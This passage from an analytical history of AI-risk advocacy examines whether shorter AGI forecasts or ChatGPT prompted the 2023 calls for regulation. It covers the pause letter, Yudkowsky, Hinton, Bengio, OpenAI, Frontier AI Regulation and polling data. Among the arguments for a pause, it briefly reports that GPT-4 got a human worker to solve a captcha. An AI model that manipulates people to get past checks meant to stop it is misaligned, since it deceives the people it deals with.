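A reader of Campos's post objected that nobody should plan around a single date. The reader argued that moving the median by two years changes the probability of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points, and that risky strategies tend to look good only to people who are overconfident about the date. Campos agreed that large funders should plan for the whole range, but thought individuals and small organisations lacked the resources to do so. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) later distinguished how likely a timeline is from how much good people could do if it turned out to be right.

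### Proposals that did not depend on a date

A few people asked governments to do more in these years, but not because they thought AGI was close. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that governments should continuously measure what AI systems can do and how they affect people. They said technical progress kept surprising governments, which then had no good way to respond. Their examples were problems that already existed, such as facial recognition, deepfakes, and biased vision and language systems.

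Whittlestone and Clark proposed fairly modest measures. They suggested starting with small pilot projects and did not ask for privileged access to companies' intellectual property. An American standards agency had already tested over a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in how well they worked for different groups of people. Governments could run such tests continuously instead of once. They could also track research benchmarks and see which countries and companies controlled the data, talent and compute.

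Whittlestone and Clark used the scaling laws as evidence that some progress is predictable. Since language models become more powerful with more compute, a government that knows who is using large amounts of it gets early warning of more powerful models. But they gave no date for AGI, and their case would be just as good if AGI were fifty years away. People who favoured waiting could also support monitoring, because a government can easily stop it and will learn something in the meantime. Whittlestone and Clark warned that without monitoring, unpleasant surprises would lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

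Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI and had commented on Flynn's draft in 2017, went further in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022). He listed getting serious AI regulation started among the things people should do as quickly as possible whatever their timelines. He accepted that someone expecting AGI in one year should act differently from someone expecting it in a hundred, but thought smaller differences rarely mattered. In 2020, he and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images by 2022. They were right, but he said this foresight had not helped them prepare very much.

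One reader replied that timelines matter a great deal for expensive projects, because if the chance of AGI in the next ten years doubles, it is worth spending twice as much on something useful only if AGI arrives by then. Brundage agreed that this might apply to funding a laboratory or buying compute, but thought it applied less to the policy work he had in mind.

Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, challenged the field's reluctance most directly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (22 December 2022), she complained that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed, without much thought, the idea of slowing it down. The essay came out three weeks after ChatGPT, but she had been making the argument in conversation for many months.

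A common objection was that if one side slows down, a less careful rival will win. Grace tested this with a simple game between two players who each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and both players lose 10. Otherwise, a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. The average results for one player are:

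| | The other player builds | The other player doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Don't build | −10 | 0 |

Each player should do whatever the other does, so if both expect restraint, neither has a reason to build. With these payoffs, this holds when the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Building is always better below that range and never better above it. Grace wanted to show that people could not simply assume they were in an arms race, and she did not claim that her numbers were realistic.

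The date of AGI doesn't affect this calculation. It matters somewhat more for the value of a delay, since two extra years add proportionally more to a five-year timeline than to a forty-year one. Grace was also writing for people with short timelines. In a tweet that peterhartree (2022) quoted when sharing the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, she addressed those who believed that AI was "going to destroy the world soon". But in the essay she mainly answers other objections, such as that technology is unstoppable, that ordinary people would never understand the risk, and that AI researchers would feel betrayed.

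She also answered the fear of bad laws, arguing that ignorant regulators slow things down all the time without meaning to, so a government that only wants to slow AI doesn't need to understand it very well. If this is right, advocates need much less strategic clarity than Flynn or Muehlhauser thought. But the argument assumes that slower progress is better, and Muehlhauser had found no agreement on that question. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that restrictions might fall hardest on the companies that cared most about safety. He added that restrictions might let unused computing power and better algorithms build up, making it easier for a dangerous AI to take over later.

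Grace tentatively guessed that some measures to slow AI in the near term would be good, but said she could go either way. She wanted people in the field to think seriously about the question, and did not ask any government to pass a particular law.

### The survey of late 2022

Open Philanthropy commissioned the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which the think tank Rethink Priorities ran in October and November 2022. It went to 229 people who knew about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. They said how they would feel about money going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and when they expected transformative AI. They also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and described how they thought humanity might get through the transition safely.

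The survey announced in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) was the best opportunity before GPT-4 to find out whether people with shorter timelines were keener on advocacy, because the same people answered questions about both. The public announcement, a forum post of 17 March, doesn't report that comparison. It also gives no forecasts and no figures for how much support any goal received, including goals that involve advocacy. MichaelA and MaxRa kept the results in a separate folder with rules about what readers could share. The survey shows that the field took both questions seriously, but the announcement doesn't show whether one affected the other.

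The survey's stated purpose is more informative. In a post three days after GPT-4 came out, and nearly three years after GPT-3, its organisers described limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck for the field, citing Muehlhauser. Open Philanthropy would have had little reason to commission such a survey if shorter forecasts had already convinced most people in the field that they knew what to ask governments for.

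### Were shorter forecasts enough?

Two clear cases show that a shorter forecast was not enough by itself to turn people into campaigners. Campos thought AGI might well come before 2030 but advised against relying on national policy. The person who wrote the fire-alarm post kept a forecast of three to seven years but gave up the campaign. Muehlhauser and Karnofsky are less conclusive cases, because Karnofsky's published forecast had hardly moved and Muehlhauser gave no earlier range for crunch time to compare with the one he published in 2021.

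A slower effect is harder to rule out. Cotra published her shorter timeline in August 2022 and Barnett published his in December, so they and their readers had only a few months before GPT-4 to change jobs, work out proposals and find allies. They may also have talked to officials privately, which would leave little public record. Muehlhauser published his own list of ideas for American AI policy in April 2023, less than two years after reporting that the field agreed on almost nothing.

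Shorter forecasts could also have made people more willing to act on policy without being enough to make them act. If a chance to influence legislation suddenly arose, someone who expected AGI in 2035 might drop everything to take it, while someone who expected it in 2060 might ignore it. There was little such chance until early 2023, so these two people could have behaved the same way for years.

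## How openly did the appeals of 2023 rest on timelines?

Only five of eleven prominent appeals for action on AI made between March and October 2023 gave a forecast of AGI as a reason to act. Four others pointed to the speed of recent progress without saying when AGI would arrive, and two did neither. Several of the forecasts were worded so cautiously that people who had advised waiting in 2017 could have agreed with them.

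### Eleven appeals

The campaign began about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, founder of the Quebec research institute Mila, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* (2023). By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures.

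Eliezer Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), published in TIME, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. In April Muehlhauser published twelve tentative ideas for American AI policy. Early in May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Greg Colbourn posted *AGI rising* (2023), a plea for an immediate moratorium, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Later that month OpenAI's leaders published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several AI companies had signed.

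In July, Bengio and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. The same month, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out how governments might regulate the most capable models. In October, 25 academics and other experts made a joint appeal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The paper first appeared under a slightly different title, and the journal Science published a revised version in May 2024.

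The table sorts these appeals by their stated reason for acting at that moment. An appeal counts as resting on a forecast only if its author said when AGI, or something close to it, might arrive and used that estimate to argue for action.

| Reason for urgency | Appeal | Date (2023) | Claim about time | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of AGI | *AGI rising* | Early May | AGI is "basically here", and there may be only months left to act | A global moratorium and strict limits on compute and data |
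| Forecast of AGI | Hinton's interviews | May | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, where he had once expected 30 to 50 or more | No further scaling until developers know whether they can control the systems |
| Forecast of AGI | OpenAI | 22 May | AI better than experts in most fields is "conceivable" within ten years | Coordination between developers and, eventually, an international inspectorate |
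| Forecast of AGI | Bengio's testimony | 25 July | Human-level AI within a few years or decades, where he had once expected decades or centuries | National and international regulation, and more safety research |
| Forecast of AGI | Bengio and colleagues | October | AI better than people in many critical areas is possible in this decade or the next | A third of AI research budgets for safety, and governments ready to license or halt development |
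| Pace of progress | Future of Life Institute | 22 March | Laboratories have been racing in "recent months" | A pause of at least six months |
| Pace of progress | Muehlhauser | April | "Much has changed" in two years | Twelve policies, including licences for frontier models |
| Pace of progress | Anderljung and colleagues | July | The next generation of models could be dangerous | Safety standards, reporting rules and enforcement, possibly through licences |
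| Pace of progress | Amodei's testimony | 25 July | AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks in two to three years | Secure supply chains, a testing regime and money for research on testing |
| Neither | Yudkowsky | 29 March | Making AI safe could take 30 years or more | An indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs |
| Neither | Center for AI Safety | 30 May | None | Treating the risk of extinction as a global priority |

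Muehlhauser is a borderline case because he justified regulation by the size of the risk and cited recent advances mainly to explain why he was publishing his ideas then. Amodei did give a date, but for a particular kind of misuse.

### Forecasts that carried the argument

Of the appeals in the table, Colbourn's post depends most on its forecast. He thought GPT-4 was already close to human level at language, and that the methods behind it would probably scale to AGI. He expected academics or Google DeepMind to produce a stronger model soon. People would then equip that model with planning software and other tools, and use it to help build a better one within weeks. Machines would carry out the next steps in days, and then in hours.

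He considered the obvious objections about compute and data. He estimated that $10 billion would buy about a hundred times as much compute as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and that Google or Microsoft could easily afford it. Andy Jones had made the same overhang argument in 2020 about an older model. He also suggested that Google could record more words in a day through phone microphones than OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. These points show that more compute and data were within reach, but not that a slightly better model could design its own successor in weeks, which he needed to show to justify saying "months" rather than just "soon".

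The forecast also determined his advice, most of which would make no sense if AGI were twenty years away. Flynn in 2017 and Muehlhauser in 2021 had told people to build careers and wait. Colbourn told anyone just starting out in alignment research to consider campaigning for a pause, because he thought they wouldn't have time to become useful without one. He asked readers to "drop everything else", and wrote that the fire alarm was going off whether or not effective altruism's leaders supported it.

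Hinton and Bengio are the only people in the table who gave both an old and a new estimate. Hinton told the New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer believed this. He soon gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He based this partly on a comparison with the brain. He told MIT Technology Review that large language models have far fewer connections than a brain but seem to know far more than any one person, so their way of learning might be better than ours.

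Hinton had seen the problem as one for later generations, but because of his new estimate he thought he should speak about it himself. He was less sure what anyone should do. He thought companies should not scale up their systems further until they knew whether they could control them, but he did not propose a programme of legislation.

Bengio connected timelines to policy more directly. He told the senators that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it could come within a few years or decades. The short end of that range, about five years, worried him most because governments and researchers would need longer than that to prepare. He concluded that they had to start at once. His new range was very wide, but his argument holds as long as there is a reasonable chance of the early dates.

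Both men had revised their estimates substantially, but the new ones were close to forecasts that others had already published. Five to twenty years from 2023 is 2028 to 2043, a range that includes Cotra's 2022 median of 2040 for transformative AI. The new estimates were notable mainly because the two men were among the best-known researchers in the field.

### Forecasts almost anyone could accept

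OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made a weaker claim and gave no probability. They wrote that it was "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

Their case still needed the forecast. OpenAI judged the risks of existing systems to be about as serious as those of other internet technologies, and did not want governments to require licences or audits for models below a high threshold of capability. The inspectorate it proposed, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would deal only with systems far more powerful than any that existed. Someone who thought such systems were impossible, or a century off, would have had no reason to want it. (The threshold would also have left OpenAI's own products alone.)

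OpenAI's appeal was less urgent than the others that gave forecasts. OpenAI said that "now is a good time to start thinking", that an inspectorate would probably be needed eventually, and that companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of what it might require. It also argued that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and might require global surveillance. Expecting rapid progress led OpenAI to call for managed development, whereas it led Colbourn to demand a ban.

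*Superintelligence* (2023), a commentary in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, noted how quickly OpenAI's language had changed. The company's official blog did not use the word "superintelligence" from 2015 to 2022. In February 2023 Altman wrote about it as a long-term matter, and three months later he wanted people to start thinking about how to govern it. GPT-4 probably doesn't explain the change, since OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022. The commentary's full title attributes to OpenAI the claim that "we have 10 years to prepare", which presents a conceivable outcome as a deadline.

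Bengio and colleagues were similarly careful in their October paper. They wrote that nobody knew how long it would take to develop the abilities AI still lacked, but that people had to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans in many critical areas "within the current decade or the next". They supported this with figures on the inputs to AI rather than with forecasts. In the revised version, they reported that each year spending on training the best models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. They added that technology companies had enough cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger.

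The October paper's phrase "the current decade or the next" covers the years to about 2040. In 2016, Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. In 2018, when the field's advice was still to wait, Dafoe had put the chance of AI outperforming all humans at all tasks within two decades at roughly 25%. Either of them could have agreed with the paper's sentence about timing without changing his mind. The same is true of OpenAI's ten years, because Dafoe had put the chance within a decade at about 10%.

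These two appeals rest openly on a timeline, but not on a *shortened* one. People now drew a different conclusion from a possibility of this size. Flynn had worried that acting too early might itself do lasting damage, whereas Bengio and colleagues reasoned that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

A possibility can justify urgency if the stakes are high. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, argued that campaigners should stop quoting the median date for AGI and take as their deadline the date by which it has a 10% chance of arriving. By that standard, Karnofsky's forecast, made seven years before the pause letter, implied a deadline of 2036 or sooner.

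### Counting in models instead of years

The pause letter asks readers whether they should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate away fulfilling jobs, or create minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them, but it gives no date for any of this. To argue that the time to act had come, the Future of Life Institute quoted OpenAI, which had written in February that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of compute. The institute replied, "That point is now." Its evidence was that systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, for which it cited OpenAI's GPT-4 report and a Microsoft study of the same model.

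The Future of Life Institute was more open about its beliefs two days after Bengio signed. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, said that the institute worked on the assumption that AGI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected". The institute conceded that it might be wrong.

The institute told readers who thought AGI was hype that they could still support a pause, because AI was growing more powerful whatever one called it. It mentioned a drug-discovery model that researchers had used to generate new biochemical weapons, and a test in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a captcha for it. The institute itself held a short timeline but left it out of the letter.

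Anderljung and colleagues came closest to explaining how an appeal can be made without a timeline. They defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They did not think existing models met this definition. But specific abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow, and developers may not notice them until after release, so they considered it "prudent" to assume that the next generation might qualify. They suggested initially identifying such models by a very large amount of training compute, perhaps 10^26 FLOP or more.

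Anderljung and colleagues treated ignorance as a reason to act, whereas Flynn had treated it as a reason to wait. But Flynn did not know which policies would help, while they did not know which model would be dangerous, and testing models before release is a sensible response to that second problem. They still acknowledged the risk of regulating too much and Flynn's other concern, path dependence.

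The appeals of 2023 also had a reason for haste that has nothing to do with AGI, which is that copies of a model are hard to recall. Meta meant to give LLaMA only to approved researchers, but it was on public websites within a week of its announcement. A rule passed after a dangerous model has spread comes too late, even if AGI is fifty years away.

The paper's summary says that "forecasts of future AI progress", along with the risks of existing models, prompted calls for oversight. A footnote adds that AI had often progressed faster than forecasters expected, and cites the MMLU results that had also surprised Cotra. But the paper's argument depends only on the claim that the next models might be much more capable.

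Amodei's testimony included a dated warning that did not depend on a forecast of AGI. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts to find out how much its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Existing models could supply some of the difficult steps, but only partly and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from this and saw a substantial risk that models would fill in the missing steps within two to three years. A model could do this and still be unable to run a company or carry out most research, so a senator who expected AGI in 2070 could accept the warning in full.

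Muehlhauser's list is more puzzling because he himself had advised waiting. In 2021 he had found very little consensus on which policy goals would do more good than harm. Two years later he named twelve he tentatively favoured. They included licences for large clusters of chips and for developing frontier models, security features built into chips, outside safety tests, incident reports, and a way to shut down data centres quickly. He also wanted governments to clarify developers' liability for concrete harms. In 2017 Flynn had been unable to say whether strict liability would help, and Muehlhauser did not settle that either.

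Muehlhauser wrote that "much has changed", but did not say exactly what. He mentioned recent advances, the discussion that followed them and a political landscape that could shift quickly. He based his case for regulation on the survey finding that about half of experts saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. He did not update his 2021 range for the start of crunch time.

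Muehlhauser based his views on a strategic picture like the one in Karnofsky's essays, which put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 10%, so a timeline was in the background. But Karnofsky had published that figure in 2021, when both men were urging caution. Muehlhauser also did not claim that the old uncertainty had gone. He warned that any of the twelve ideas might prove harmful and that none was ready to implement.

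### A timeline for safety

In TIME, Yudkowsky repeated his 2022 prediction that AI would kill everyone, but he gave no year. The closest he came to giving one was writing that a child called Nina might live if governments adopted his policy.

Yudkowsky did estimate how long it would take to make superhuman AI safe. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to reach the AI of 2023, and he thought safety could reasonably take at least half as long. If safety takes 30 years, AGI is dangerous if it arrives before about 2053. Even on Cotra's 2020 forecast, which had a median of about 2050, transformative AI would be slightly more likely than not to arrive before then. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore does not require a short timeline, although it does require his view that unsafe AI would almost certainly kill everyone.

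His critics attacked that view and his proposal that governments be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued mostly about whether the proposal was sane, and hardly discussed when AGI would arrive. One wrote that the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who, like most experts, put it below 20%.

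The Center for AI Safety's statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no timeline, and the comparison makes sense without one because people plan for pandemics without knowing when the next will come. The statement also doesn't commit its signatories to any particular policy.

### Why leave out the date?

No one who left out a forecast explained why, so the reasons have to be inferred. The best evidence is that texts more people had to agree on tended to give longer timelines, or none. Colbourn, writing alone, spoke of months. Hinton and Bengio, speaking for themselves, gave ranges that began within a few years. OpenAI's three leaders called ten years conceivable, and the October paper, with 25 authors, allowed for nearly two decades. *Frontier AI Regulation*, with 24 authors, gave no date, and neither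 did the two statements that collected hundreds or thousands of signatures.

Hinton gave his estimate of 5 to 20 years in early May, signed a statement with no date for AGI at the end of that month, and put his name to a vaguer estimate in October. Because the same person endorsed all three, his own opinion can't explain the difference. Bengio helped the Future of Life Institute with its March letter, which gave no date, and offered the Senate a range in July, though he may have revised his estimate in between. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser are exceptions to the pattern, since each wrote alone and gave no date for AGI.

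Signatories of the pause letter disagreed about timelines. Elon Musk had said in 2022 that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, and another signatory, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, had publicly offered to bet against him. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that not all signatories fully agreed with it, and did not think full consensus on the difficult issues was possible.

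The institute could have cited a forecast. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, had co-founded Metaculus, whose forecasters then expected "weakly general AI" by about 2026. The chief executive of Metaculus also signed the letter. The institute probably chose to leave such numbers out.

A predicted date for AGI is also easy to attack, and it can pass without AGI arriving. One reader of Yudkowsky's article worried that if nothing very bad happened for a few years, people would decide the "doomsayers" had overreacted and would be harder to alarm the next time. An appeal that mentions only rapid progress carries less of this risk. Some people may also have feared that announcing AGI was near would tempt governments to race to build it, as Campos had warned in 2022.

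Or the authors may have thought they didn't need a date. Brundage, a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, had argued the year before that people should get serious regulation started whatever their timelines. Ordinary readers may not need a date either. Another forum reader showed the TIME article to four friends outside the movement. One wanted to slow AI down because experts took the danger seriously, and another wanted safeguards because AI was powerful, poorly understood and developing fast. Neither reason involves a forecast, though four friends are too small a sample to prove much.

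The clearest statement on the subject comes from the revised October paper, in which Bengio and colleagues wanted measures that would be politically feasible "despite disagreement and uncertainty about AI timelines". They proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress is slow. They also wanted developers to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. People who expect little from AI should not mind this requirement much, since it is easier to show that a weak system is safe.

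Such rules let people with very different forecasts support the same law. But someone has to hire the experts, develop the tests and pass the law before a model reaches the threshold. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to build these capacities immediately, and a person who expected AGI in 2070 could reasonably ask why the work had to start in 2023.

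## Was it the forecasts or ChatGPT that brought on the advocacy?

ChatGPT fits the timing of the 2023 campaign better than shorter forecasts do. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and the pause letter followed less than four months later. People who had shortened their timelines in 2020 or 2021 mostly went a year or more without campaigning. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 also shortened some people's timelines. If the same models changed both the forecasts and the politics, the dates alone can't show which change led to the advocacy.

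### Four explanations

Two other things had changed by 2023. Researchers had done more work on specific proposals, such as compute thresholds, licences and tests for dangerous abilities, and senior scientists were beginning to speak about the danger. The four explanations make different predictions:

| What set off the advocacy | When it should begin | Who should take part |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts had shortened | Soon after the updates of 2020 to 2022 | People who expect AGI soon |
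| ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made politicians and the public receptive | After November 2022 | People with long timelines as well as short ones |
| Proposals had matured | Once somebody had worked out the details | People with a specific law to recommend |
| Senior scientists had spoken out | After Bengio and Hinton did so, in March and May 2023 | People who had feared that nobody would take them seriously |

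### What the dates rule out

Seven of the eleven appeals in the previous section appeared within eleven weeks of GPT-4's release. GPT-3 was almost three years old by then, and Cotra had published her shorter timeline the summer before. Although one person might well take seven months to turn a new forecast into a campaign, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Hinton and OpenAI's leaders held quite different views about AGI, and it would be odd for them all to be ready in the same spring unless something else had happened.

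The detailed proposals came too late to explain the advocacy. *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in July. In April, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* that experts had only begun to draft the details of most of his ideas. Around the same time, Open Philanthropy announced in its newsletter that Karnofsky was taking three months' leave to research safety standards that could stop laboratories from deploying dangerous systems. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) described governments and companies that felt pressure to act but did not know what to do, with concrete proposals still "in short supply". GovAI exists to fill that gap, so it had some interest in pointing it out, but its description agrees with Muehlhauser's.

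Campaigners had a precedent in the American government's October 2022 restrictions on exports of advanced chips. Muehlhauser suggested using the threshold in those rules to decide which chips a government should track. He also saw the rules as a model for global regulation, in which the United States acts first and then persuades other countries to follow.

Bengio helped with the pause letter, so his support began with the campaign, not before it. Hinton spoke out only in May, after the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article and Muehlhauser's list, so he may have made the campaign much larger, but he didn't start it. Muehlhauser cited a survey of experts in support of regulation, but he added that paragraph the day after he published the list.

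### Did ChatGPT change public opinion?

Most Americans seem to have favoured regulating AI before they had heard of ChatGPT. Rethink Priorities cites a Harris-MITRE poll from November 2022 in which 82% of adults supported government regulation. In late January 2023, Monmouth University (2023) repeated several questions from 2015 in a poll of 805 adults. The share who had heard a lot about AI had risen from 12% to 35%, and 60% had heard of products like ChatGPT. But 41% expected AI to do more harm than good, almost the same as in 2015 (42%).

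The share of people worried that AI might eventually threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% to 55% over eight years. But the increase could have come at any point in that period, and people who had followed AI news closely were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing.

Public concern about AI rose mainly in 2023. Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) reported that 37% of people surveyed by the Pew Research Center were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, and 38% in 2022. Pew ran the 2022 survey in December, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so the release had not yet had much effect. By early August 2023 the figure was 52%, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). Concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points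 among those who had heard a little, so growing awareness can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction all came between the December and August surveys, so campaigners may themselves have created some of the concern.

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about the pause on 3 April, then tested three wordings of the question on a separate sample of 1,000 people. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 people about the pause later that month.

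| Poll | What people read before the question | Support a pause | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Over 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity" | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The same | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The same, plus critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened AI's benefits | 60% | 20% |
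| YouGov, 7–11 April | No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Some technology leaders wanted a pause and others disagreed | 51% | 25% |

Supporters clearly outnumbered opponents under every wording, but few people felt strongly about AI. Rethink Priorities found that 72% worried about it little or not at all in their daily lives, and only 4% picked it as the most likely cause of human extinction. In YouGov's second poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, but only 43% had said they were that concerned about extinction in general. Concern about one cause of extinction should not exceed concern about extinction from any cause, so the question itself probably prompted some of it. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), which drew on some 28 surveys, reported that fewer than 1% of people considered AI the most important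 political issue.

The apparent rise in support for a federal AI agency, modelled on the one that approves drugs, may also not be real. Monmouth found 55% in favour in January, and Rethink Priorities found 70% in April, but the two polls reached people in different ways and described AI differently. Their results were also far apart on another question, with 9% of people expecting more good than harm from AI in the Monmouth poll and 48% in the Rethink Priorities poll.

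Public support doesn't seem to have depended on expecting AGI soon. Rethink Priorities found that women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, but more likely to support a pause. The polls suggest that in 2023 the public was paying more attention to AI and already tended to agree with campaigners about regulation, but not that voters were putting much pressure on politicians to act.

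### The hearing and the summit

Politicians changed more visibly. On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee heard from Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a recording of software imitating his voice to read remarks written by ChatGPT. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), quotes the senior Republican, Josh Hawley, as saying that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". This is good evidence that ChatGPT mattered, since Hawley was explaining the timing of his own hearing.

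The senators' opening remarks contain no forecast of AGI. Blumenthal wanted to avoid repeating Congress's failure to act early on social media, and his "biggest nightmare" was that millions of workers would lose their jobs. He quoted Altman's remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

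The witnesses disagreed about how far to go. Altman suggested licences and tests for models above a capability threshold. Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI, and argued that a period of public attention was "precisely the time" to write them. Marcus told the senators that AGI was not that close and guessed it was 50 years away, but he still wanted independent scientists to test systems before their release, and possibly an international laboratory for AI safety. He argued that acting slowly on social media had locked in bad decisions. Flynn also worried about path dependence, and Marcus treated it as a reason to hurry.

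Marcus, who had also signed the pause letter, shows that people could press for action after ChatGPT without expecting AGI soon. But he was not one of the longtermist researchers who had advised waiting, so his example doesn't show that they would have changed their advice without short timelines.

Interest continued to grow after the hearing. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* describes three briefings for senators that summer, ending with the first classified briefing on AI alone for the whole Senate. In November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit came more than seven months after the pause letter, so it can't explain why the campaign began. It also isn't an independent measure of receptiveness, because Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Berger (2024), counted it among the events to which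 the organisation's grantees had contributed in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*.

### Why people say they changed course

Accounts from the spring of 2023 mention the public reaction at least as much as any forecast. Muehlhauser wrote in April that recent advances and discussion had led many people to ask him for policy ideas. Stein-Perlman had already noticed an opening in February, before GPT-4's release. The day after Monmouth released its poll, Stein-Perlman's *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (2023) pointed to the majority in favour of a federal agency.

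In May Gloor gave both kinds of reason. He believed that policymakers would not have listened before ChatGPT. He also thought that anyone who opposed compute limits because transformative AI was still far off would need to be very confident of a long timeline, and he saw no basis for that confidence. Some researchers thought that a few changes to GPT-4's design and a few more orders of magnitude of compute might be enough for transformative AI. Gloor considered this forecast specific enough to give a reasonable degree of strategic clarity. GPT-4 therefore helped to answer one of the old objections to advocacy, although people could know how AI might develop without knowing which law would help.

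The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, is the most informative case because it had short timelines both before and after ChatGPT. In a January strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that it "already had short timelines" but had long put more hope in technical research than in an international agreement. In 2023 it made policy and communications its main priorities and set out to persuade governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

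MIRI gave several reasons for the change. The public and policymakers had responded better than it expected, for example to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky in February and to his article in TIME. It also said the statements by Hinton and Bengio "seemed pivotal". Later in the year, its chief executive attended a Senate forum that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

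But MIRI had also lost hope in technical research. It announced in December 2020 that its main research effort had largely failed, and by 2023 it doubted that anybody would find a technical solution in time. It thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than the other plans it knew of. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also made some of its staff more pessimistic, so its forecasts had changed at least a little. MIRI was explaining the decision to its supporters some months later, and may have made the story tidier than it was. Still, it had held short timelines for years without being led to this strategy.

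Berger also separates the two influences. He wrote that some of his colleagues had expected breakthroughs like those of the previous two years, but that he had not, and that he had since come to expect AI to have larger effects. Open Philanthropy was surprised by how interested the public became, and Berger cited new laws, summits and safety institutes as evidence that work on AI risk had become more tractable.

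He gave another reason, unrelated to AI. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in late 2022, along with the FTX Future Fund, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of future funding for such work by more than half, which made its own grants more valuable. But those grants hardly grew in 2023, so new money from Open Philanthropy doesn't explain the campaign. Its earlier spending probably helped more. Berger argued that the people it had supported since 2015 were ready when politicians became interested, and that governments would have acted more slowly without them. He was naturally inclined to think well of his organisation's past grants, but Flynn had recommended this kind of preparation.

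### Motive and opportunity

These accounts fit together if short timelines gave people a motive and ChatGPT gave them an opportunity. This explanation fits MIRI and Gloor well. It also fits the failure of the 2022 fire-alarm post, which was motivated by short timelines but had little prospect of being heard. Marcus had a different motive, since he was worried about the falsehoods and unreliability of existing systems.

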